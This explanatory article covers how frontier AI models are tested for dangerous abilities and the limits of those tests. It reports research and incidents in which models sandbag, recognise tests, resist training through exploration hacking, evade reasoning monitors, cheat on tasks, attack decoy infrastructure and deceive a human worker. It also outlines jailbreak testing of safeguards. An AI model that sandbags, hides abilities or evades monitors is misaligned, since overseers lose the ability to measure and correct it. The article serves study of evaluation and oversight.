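# Testing what AI models can do as a basis for safety decisions, and the limits of such tests

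## What a capability test is and what its result can show

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when testers put real effort into the test and give the model good tools and clear instructions. The companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests during training and before release. Outside bodies do the same, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023. Developers use the results to decide whether to continue training a model, what protections to put around it and who may use it. They publish many of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its tests and safeguards. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI concluded that its new model GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems. The company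 therefore strengthened the model's protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Most of these decisions concern three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of common practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has much the same list but adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the first item. The first two domains raise concerns about direct harm. Automating AI research is a concern because a model that could do it might greatly speed up the arrival of more dangerous models.

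### Ability, propensity and risk

The field took its present shape in 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues) proposed two kinds of test for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. One measures whether a model is able to cause such harm, and the other measures propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when left to choose. The paper listed nine dangerous abilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to escape and run copies of itself elsewhere. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals are bad. Developers can apply that rule without knowing the model's goals, which are harder to test than its abilities.

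Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals, the team that later became the nonprofit METR, tested whether the model could replicate on its own. As part of this test, the team had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. OpenAI and its outside testers also evaluated the model on cyber operations and on buying certain chemical compounds. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, but the practice of testing for specific dangerous abilities before release comes from these trials.

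Risk depends on more than a model's abilities. A model that can break into a network will do little damage if its safeguards hold, if its users have no wish to attack anyone, or if the networks they attack are well defended. Safeguards here means anything that reduces the harm from an ability the model has, including training it to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, limits on access, and security against theft. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network when tested without their cyber safeguards. AISI warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public deployment.

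Estimating the probability of real harm from a test score is even harder. In biology and chemistry, studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare, expensive, and constrained by law and ethics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is unclear whether existing tests in these fields overstate or understate the risk.

### The forms of test

Tests differ in how closely they resemble the harm and in how much they cost, and the two tend to rise together.

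Question sets are the least expensive kind of capability test, and developers can run them repeatedly during training. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the biologists did. These tests measure knowledge, though, and carrying out a procedure takes more than knowing it. A test can also become saturated, which means that models score so high that it no longer shows how capable they are, and testers then need a harder one.

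In automated tasks for agents, the model takes a series of actions with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and a program checks the outcome. On AISI's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. Testers can count the tasks a model solves at least once, which shows whether it has the ability, or average its success rate, which shows how dependable the ability is. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on a different suite.

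In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists work with the model by hand and follow up whatever looks promising. Few people have the skills to do this, and the work is hard to repeat exactly, but it can find things that a fixed list of tasks would miss. Experts also test safeguards this way. AISI's testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", which are ways around a model's protections that work for many kinds of harmful request. They took 10 minutes to break one system's protections against biological misuse and over seven hours for another system released six months later.

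Simulated environments test whether a model can carry out a whole operation. In cybersecurity, the environment is usually a cyber range, a network of computers built for practising or testing attacks. The model has to find a way in, move from machine to machine and recover from its own mistakes, and a failure at any stage can end the attempt. One AISI range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the network.

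Trials with human participants come closest to showing whether a model would help people misuse it. They measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI models as for those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A ratio of odds can be much larger than the ratio of success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% in the other group, which is 2.7 times as high. The participants also only had to write a protocol, which is much easier than growing a virus.

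Few models go through all of this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can often stop testing early if a new model scores below an older one it has already judged safe. Developers run the more resource-intensive tests as scores approach a capability threshold. This is a described level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back.

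### Elicitation, and why testers turn safeguards off

A score depends on the tester's skill as well as on the model. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance through better prompts, better tools, repeated tries, more computing or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples or tasks). Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly better. When AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one leading model, its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also needed only about 13% as much text processing to reach a 25% success rate. METR found that on some agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites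 this result against academic studies that test models with little effort and report the outcome as the model's limit.

A test's result also depends on the computing budget. On "The Last Ones", older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early however much text they produced, while the newest models in AISI's results from spring 2026 were still improving steeply past a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), according to The Decoder. A test with a small token budget would have understated the newer models' abilities most.

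The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test got out of a model and what a more skilled or better funded user could get. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching the effort that a realistic adversary would make. This requires some guess about who the adversaries are, and it takes time. Independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes have as little as five days, according to an interviewee in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

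Refusals are a particular obstacle to elicitation. If a model declines to answer a question about pathogens, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered. Developers therefore keep "low-refusal" versions for testing, sometimes with extra fine-tuning in the dangerous field, and turn off the classifiers that would block requests in public use. OpenAI gave this reason in July 2026 for leaving deployment safeguards off in a cyber test.

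Another, more practical reason to test models without safeguards is that safeguards fail. In its trends report, AISI said it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and that the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Users can cheaply remove the refusals from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A test without safeguards shows the developer how much the safeguards have to hold back, but it does not measure what an ordinary user of the public product can do.

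### What success and failure show

One success proves that a model can do that task under those conditions, once the tester has excluded other explanations, such as an answer that leaked into the training data or a fault in the scoring. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field, states that evaluations can confirm that a model has an ability but "cannot definitively prove" that it lacks one. Safety decisions often need evidence that a model lacks an ability. For example, an inability argument is the claim that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm, whatever its goals. This argument depends on ruling out the ability, and failing to find it in tests does not rule it out.

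Some arithmetic shows how far short. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that ten runs all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the highest success rate still compatible with ten failures at 95% confidence, set that expression equal to 0.05 and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that failed all ten attempts at a task might still have a true success rate of about 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row one time in twenty. An attacker who also had ten tries with that model would have about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.74¹⁰). Ten is a realistic number of test attempts, since AISI's standard practice in its trends report was to repeat each task ten times per model.

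| True success rate per run | Chance that ten test runs all fail | Chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 10 tries | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 5% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 35% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 60% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 63% |

The last column matters most where failed attempts take little time or money and go unnoticed. An attacker whose first failure alerts the defenders, or who needs a month in a laboratory for each attempt, cannot make a hundred attempts.

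Running a test more times reduces the uncertainty in its result, but slowly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to harmful outputs. A tester needs 299 trials to have less than a 5% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred trials, and 2,995 for one that occurs once in a thousand. Small samples also give imprecise estimates of how often a model succeeds. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved an AISI cyber range called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). This shows that the model could solve the range, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

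All of these figures assume independent trials, and real ones often are not. Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert, each shaped by the last reply, as a single trial. Kaur proposes making each trial more informative and checking the method with a positive control, which means first trying it on a model known to have the ability and recording how often it finds that ability. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of models that have the ability and wrongly reports success for 10% of those that lack it. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model has the ability by a factor of nine. Kaur notes that developers often build suitable reference models, but almost none report the detection rate.

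Statistics of this kind account only for chance. The 26% is an upper limit on the success rate of one model with one set of prompts, tools and budget. With better tools, the model would have a new success rate, and the ten failures provide very little evidence about it. For this reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish each result as a lower bound on ability, together with the elicitation that produced it.

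In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a 2024 interview with Filan, METR's founder made a similar admission about the whole field: "We don't have good evidence of upper bounds." Barnes would be more reassured if a model could not learn a skill clearly necessary for the dangerous task, even when fine-tuned on examples of it. But in most cases, Barnes added, a model given a reasonably large set of examples does learn. Up to then, the problem had been less serious in practice than in theory. Before GPT-4's release, Barnes's team forecast how often the public would get the model to do things the team had thought impossible, and the number of such surprises was at the low end of the forecast.

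That record concerns users finding abilities that testers had missed by accident. A model could also do worse on purpose, which is called sandbagging. If it can recognize that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, it could sandbag only during tests. A positive control does not guard against sandbagging, because the reference model was trying to do well.

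## Why abilities are easier to test than goals

If a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on a capability test, testers may be able to correct for this by training it on the task and seeing how far its score rises. They have no such remedy when testing the model's goals. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described this difference in a 2023 essay, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, and later experiments have tested the assumptions behind it.

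Hubinger contrasts capability evaluations with alignment evaluations, which test when a model would try to do something and so cover both goals and propensities. Developers can make some decisions without alignment evaluations while a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. Once it might be able to cause one, those decisions depend on alignment evaluations, which Hubinger considers much less trustworthy than capability evaluations.

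### Training against a score

When a model completes a task, such as writing a working program, it shows that it can do the task, whatever its motives and whether or not it knows it is being tested. If the model fails, it may have been holding back, or "sandbagging", but the tester can still train it to raise its score. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the score. Holding back lowers the score, so training works against it. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* makes the related point that sandbagging differs from many other forms of misalignment because the model has to do badly on purpose.

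In a capability test, testers can legitimately train the model on the task, because they want to know how well it could do. Training doesn't help in this way with a test of goals. Suppose testers give a model the chance to copy itself to an outside server, and it doesn't take the chance. A model with no inclination to escape would pass this test, but so would a model that recognised the test and would have escaped otherwise. Because both get full marks, training has no error to correct. Training on the test would also destroy its value, since the model would learn to behave well there whatever it might do elsewhere.

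Hubinger sorts evaluations by what the testers do and names the assumption that each kind needs.

| What the testers do | What has to be true for the result to be reliable | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Give tasks to the model as it stands | The model is not gaming the test | Ability or goals |
| Train the model on the task by reinforcement learning, then test it | The model does not avoid the actions that would earn a reward ("exploration hacking") | Ability |
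| Train the model on worked examples, then test it on new cases of the same kind | The model does not interfere with how training changes it ("gradient hacking") | Ability |
| Examine how well the developer understands the model's inner workings | Hubinger leaves this open | Goals |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on worked examples so that it imitates good answers someone else has supplied. Reinforcement learning lets the model make its own attempts and strengthens whatever earned a reward. It suits tasks that testers can grade but cannot demonstrate, and it sometimes finds a solution that no human would have shown the model. But if the model never succeeds, there is nothing to strengthen, and training will fail even if the model has the ability. Testers can reduce this risk by first training the model on examples, even weak ones, so that it sometimes succeeds.

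Training on worked examples removes that problem, because the model doesn't choose what it trains on. To get around this, it would have to influence how training changes it, which Hubinger expects to be very difficult until models are well beyond human ability. The exceptions are models that can edit their own parameters or record commitments in an outside database. Hubinger is therefore much more confident in capability tests that include training than in those that only ask a model questions.

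### Recognising a test

Goals would be much easier to test if testers could build a test that no model would recognise, but Hubinger doubts that they can, because some evidence is far easier to check than to forge. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product can be practically impossible. A model could therefore treat every situation as a test until it met evidence that a tester could not have faked. Testers may thus be unable to disguise a test perfectly, but it does not follow that models will recognise the tests they actually meet. A model that cautious would also behave well through most of its real use.

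Some of the situations that matter most are impossible to stage. Testers want to know what a model does when it believes nobody is watching, but they have to watch it to find out. They can try to make it believe it is unobserved, but then the result depends on the deception working. High-stakes situations are also hard to stage convincingly. A test might put a model in apparent control of critical infrastructure, but few developers would yet give a model that control in practice. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in tasks for which models are probably not yet used, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

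*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes the problem. If a model's behavior depends on any feature that correlates with being tested, a finite set of tests cannot establish how the model behaves when that feature is absent. The dependence could be strategic or an accident of training, such as a habit tied to the format of test questions, and the test results would look the same either way.

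Researchers measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test, or by asking it to tell records of tests from records of real use. By either measure, recent models often recognise tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Needham and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, when they showed that leading models could distinguish the two kinds of record. An outside evaluator has since declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading model, because the model so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

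Models that recognise they are being tested do not always behave differently. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The model's internal activity also appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, but the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### A working exploit and an untouched decoy

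OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, contains evidence about both abilities and goals. To test ability, experts set the model to work on a well-protected web browser. Astra built a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Anyone with the chain can run it and see that it works, so the result would hold even if Astra had known it was being tested.

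OpenAI built a test of conduct with decoy targets because agents had compromised an outside company's systems while taking a cyber evaluation. The test used the hardest tasks from that evaluation and gave the model an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests when run without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 48% for Sol and zero for Astra in a test it describes in similar terms.

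Sol's figure is solid evidence of a bad tendency under those conditions, since the model did what the testers feared. Astra's zero is evidence of good conduct only to the extent that Astra behaves in real work as it did in the test. The more often Astra could tell that it was in a test, the less reassuring its zero is.

A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose a model leaves decoys alone whenever it recognises a test and otherwise goes after them with probability a. If it recognises a fraction r of tests, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is

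(1 − (1 − r)a)ⁿ

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test but oversteps its limits in 56% of other runs (a = 0.56, as for Sol), the value of a clean record depends on how often it recognises tests. If it recognises half of them, the chance of twenty clean runs is 0.72²⁰, or about 0.1%, so such a record would nearly rule out this behaviour. If it recognises 99% of them, the chance is about 89% for twenty clean runs and still 57% for a hundred. A model that always respected its limits would also produce a clean record, so the results could hardly be used to distinguish the two. More runs help only if the model sometimes mistakes the test for real work.

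Nobody knows r for Astra. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. That figure covers only Apollo's own tests, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors, according to Transformer, a publication on AI, so the true rate may be higher. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

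OpenAI has partly moved towards this view. Six days after release, it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the decoy test related to the model's training. It also stated that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Objections to the argument

Some tendencies are easy to see and count. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. In the results available in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Differences this large are useful to anyone choosing a model. Because the tasks resemble everyday use, applying the results to that use requires less extrapolation than applying those of a staged catastrophe to a real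 one. Developers can get even closer to everyday use by replaying real work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

This objection shows that some propensities can be measured. But testers can only measure a rate for behaviour that occurs often enough to count, in conditions they can reproduce. A model could complete thousands of ordinary tasks honestly and still do something harmful in a rare situation with high stakes and weak oversight. Testers could learn almost nothing about that situation from the model's average behaviour on ordinary tasks.

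Audits can also find bad goals that a model makes no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit methods on models trained to sabotage the company. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, and the study's conclusion covers only overt sabotage.

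Another reply is that testers could use interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, instead of relying on behaviour. If this research could identify a model's goals, it would not matter how well the model behaved in a test. In his essay, Hubinger hopes to test goals this way, but admits that nobody yet knew how to check whether a developer understands a model well enough. Researchers have made some progress. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues, who altered a model's internal activity so that it behaved more as it would in real use than as if it were in a test. But researchers also need to validate their readings of internal activity. They can check a reading of an ability against a completed task, but have no equally firm standard for a goal, except in models they have deliberately trained to have a particular goal.

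Ability also depends on context, so the contrast with goals is not a clean one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, describes outside tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered any prompt that the safeguards had flagged. Through the programming interface, the same prompt produced a refusal. Some scores therefore measured a mixture of two models, or of a model and its safeguards. But testers can record and vary this kind of context. They can turn the safeguards off, add tools and run the task again, whereas they cannot switch off a model's belief that it is being tested.

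### Password-locked models

Hubinger's argument depends above all on the empirical claim that training brings out abilities a model is hiding. Natural examples are hard to study because nobody knows about an ability that a model hides successfully. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding abilities in models.

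On one definition, an ability is hidden from a tester if the model possesses it but the tester does not know a prompt that brings it out. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it, which means giving high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs for the task. A reasonable prompt is one that does not supply the ability itself. For translating French words, an instruction to answer like a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French dictionary is not.

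The researchers built such models by training a capable model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. A tester without the password would see only the weak performance, while the researchers could use the password to measure the model's real ability. They then tried to recover the strong performance through training alone, without the password.

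Most of the experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. They covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of faults in code. When a task required a long written answer, supervised fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because the letter of a correct option carries much less information than a full solution.

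Recovery also spread from one subject to another. Models trained on demonstrations from one part of a locked subject usually improved on the other parts too, even when the researchers had locked the parts with different passwords. This matters for safety testing because testers rarely have good examples of every dangerous task. But training on a kind of task that the researchers had not locked did little to restore performance on the locked ones.

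Training worked much less well when the demonstrations came from a weaker model and were often wrong. The locked model came to outperform the weaker model but often remained far below its own hidden level, and more examples did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues applied this finding to Anthropic's tests of Claude 3's biological, chemical and cyber abilities. Anthropic had trained Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and the finding weakens the conclusions such a test can support.

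When they had no demonstrations, the researchers used reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds, and they trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and fault-finding. It did much worse in mathematics, where the weak model that the locked model imitated rarely found a right answer. When the locked model imitated random output, reinforcement learning failed entirely.

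This pattern arises because training can only reward correct solutions that the model produces. A model that gets one attempt in a hundred right will produce about six correct solutions in the first round of 640 attempts, and training can build on those. If it gets only one in a million right, there is about a 3% chance of even one success in all 32,000 attempts over the 50 rounds. Training then almost never has anything to reward, even though the ability may be fully present.

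These results may not fully extend to a model that hides an ability for reasons of its own. The researchers had trained a simple rule into their models, and further training might remove such a rule more easily than a disposition that arose in another way. They tested this on a very small model that had learned the lock from the start. Unlocking it took two to four times as much data, although the total remained small. In a commentary on the paper, Roger and Greenblatt called the results a moderate reason to doubt that scheming models, which conceal bad goals, could sandbag effectively on tasks of this kind. They thought it likely that 100 ideal demonstrations would close 95% of the gap on a similarly narrow task. They were less confident about reinforcement learning, and about whether recovery would spread between subjects if a model were trying to prevent it.

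The experiments offer little protection against a dishonest developer. A company that wanted to hide its model's abilities could probably interfere with the training meant to reveal them.

### Finding sandbagging and removing it

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which of their models were hiding an ability, but real testers don't, and they must also avoid mistaking a lack of ability for concealment. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) reported an exercise that reproduced this uncertainty. AISI ran it with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic.

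A red team prepared five models. Two were password-locked to perform below their ability on at least one test. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. In the first phase, the blue team could not train the models. It had 160 person-hours to read their answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple statistical detectors applied to a model's internal activity.

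The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and said it was confident that only one model, Cedar, was fit for use. But Cedar was a sandbagger, trained to imitate a weaker model so closely that the blue team found nothing suspicious in its answers. One of the harmless models was a copy of a small, weak model with extra layers that only added to its size. The team had expected a model of that size to be more capable and took its mistakes as signs of concealment.

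In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct demonstration raised its scores sharply, and the team identified it as a sandbagger. The team's overall score was still only two out of five. The team ran out of time to try the method on the task where the other sandbagger, Oak, was underperforming, and dropped its earlier, correct suspicion of Oak. Later analysis showed that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on that task by about 35 percentage points.

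Training was better at removing sandbagging than at proving that it had occurred. One demonstration of the right task brought both sandbaggers to their full performance, but it also raised the scores of some harmless models, in one case by 10 points. Oak improved by more than the password alone could explain, so training had apparently also taught it something new. This ambiguity is only a limited problem for a capability test. If the test is meant to measure what a model could do in the hands of someone able to train it, the score after training is the relevant one, whatever caused the rise. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the test tasks themselves as a precaution. Demonstrations of other tasks, and training the model not to refuse, did not work reliably.

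The exercise involved one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier trial round, so it cannot give a general detection rate. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags through its own reasoning.

Methods that look for sandbagging without training the model have had mixed results. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that ordinary models get steadily worse as random noise is added to their parameters, while sandbagging models often improve before they decline. In the first phase of the AISI exercise, probes gave the best evidence against Cedar, but they also reacted to the harmless models' odd habits, and the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on their results. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites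 work by Natarajan and colleagues in which probes' performance varied between models and transferred poorly between types of deception.

Evaluators can also monitor a model's written reasoning, but this may be getting less dependable. OpenAI reported that Astra was able to escape the company's monitors when instructed to underperform in evaluations and avoid detection. This shows that Astra can conceal sandbagging, but not that it does so uninstructed. It does mean that clean reasoning records are weaker evidence than they were for earlier models.

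Researchers have also tested the failure that Hubinger thought most likely to defeat reinforcement learning. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid successful attempts on selected biosecurity and AI research tasks. The models resisted reinforcement learning while keeping their performance on related tasks. One common form of this training strengthens attempts that score above the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group of identical failures. However, monitors and added noise could detect these models, and supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples quickly restored the hidden abilities. Jang and colleagues also found that current leading models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back their exploration when they have enough information about their training, though this is well short of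 carrying out such a plan and sustaining it through training.

The remaining case, which Greenblatt and colleagues had marked as difficult, is a model whose abilities exceed those of anyone who could demonstrate the task or check the answer. Ryd and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, trained a model to sandbag and then tried to recover its performance using only weaker models as supervisors. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to produce wrong answers that the supervisor accepted. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered between 88% and 99% of full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*.

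These figures held only while the model could not distinguish training from deployment. When it could, and the supervisor was very weak, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science, because the model could answer well during training and return to sandbagging afterwards. On a task with a reliable score, this strategy would not hide an ability, since the good answers given in training would already have shown testers what the model could do. The strategy is more dangerous in work that nobody can check, such as some safety research, where developers need the model to keep doing its best after training.

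## How company frameworks and laws tie test results to release

A test result alone does not settle whether a company should release a model. Developers explain how they decide in safety frameworks, public documents that link levels of dangerous ability to protections. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Companies wrote these documents voluntarily, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

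### From a threat to a decision

The companies follow much the same steps but use different terms for them. They begin with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could lead to severe harm and what currently stands in the way. One threat model in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns people with basic technical training who want to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI uses it to set a capability threshold, which a model reaches if it could give such people meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021.

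Directly testing whether a model gives that much help can take months of laboratory work, so developers run quicker tests first. OpenAI uses automated tests and decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have crossed the threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its equivalent an "alert threshold", which is meant to flag a model early enough that it will not reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment.

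According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company used to require a sixfold safety buffer and run new tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with training efficiency. A model that passed with exactly that buffer would still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold at the next round of tests. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts because it did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

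If early tests raise concerns, the company tests the model more thoroughly. OpenAI's fuller assessments can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and tests by outside evaluators. The company then has to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or might have, and the third answer is common. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for regulators, adds that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI reached that conclusion about GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026, as its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced.

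If a company adds safeguards only after proving that a model has an ability, it will underprotect the model whenever testers fail to elicit that ability. Inconclusive tests lead to more protection if the company must instead rule the ability out before going without the safeguards.

Once a company decides to treat a threshold as crossed, it chooses safeguards, tests them and estimates the remaining risk. For its most serious thresholds, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that this risk is acceptable. Executives or a committee then decide whether to go ahead.

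The thresholds in this sequence mainly describe what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI fully tracks only risks that are measurable, plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Sandbagging and self-replication do not yet meet these criteria, so OpenAI studies them without setting thresholds. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans to use elicitation that overcomes it, or else to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score. Google's threshold for misalignment also concerns ability. A model reaches it when its situational awareness and stealth are good enough that Google cannot rule out the model undermining human control. Google considers evidence about the model's propensities afterwards, when it assesses the remaining risk.

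### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three. It dates from April 2025, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July, and in December Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version.

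| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | Any frontier model meant for release; an internal agent that substantially advances the frontier; a major change, such as publishing a model's weights | The first external release of a new frontier model; later versions if they are materially more capable | A report on all public models every three to six months; extra analysis when a public or internal model goes significantly beyond those already analysed |
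| What a crossed threshold requires | At "High", strong security and, for misuse risks, safeguards before release. At "Critical", safeguards during development as well | Safeguards and a safety case before release; security at a recommended level or one Google judges adequate | For biological and chemical weapons, protections at least as strong as today's. For automated AI research, work on security, monitoring and alignment, with external review |
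| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group | An "appropriate governance function", not named | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule | The board | Not specified | The board and a separate trust must approve if the case relies heavily on comparison with rivals |

The frameworks differ most in what they require before release. A model can cause harm while it is still inside the company, for instance if someone steals it or if it sabotages the research it is helping with. OpenAI's framework has the strictest rule. If a model reaches its "Critical" level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google requires misuse safeguards only for external release. For models that can speed up AI research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use, but not as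 a condition of further development. Anthropic has no threshold that by itself stops development, although its reports must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

In each company, the people who decide on release also run the business. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can act without it. OpenAI's board may reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, receive each risk report after the chief executive has approved it. They must approve it themselves only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

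All three companies let rivals' conduct affect their own requirements. Google may count it in a model's favour that a similar public model has weaker protections, since releasing another then adds less risk. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. This reasoning can be sound for any one release but still do damage if every company uses it, because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

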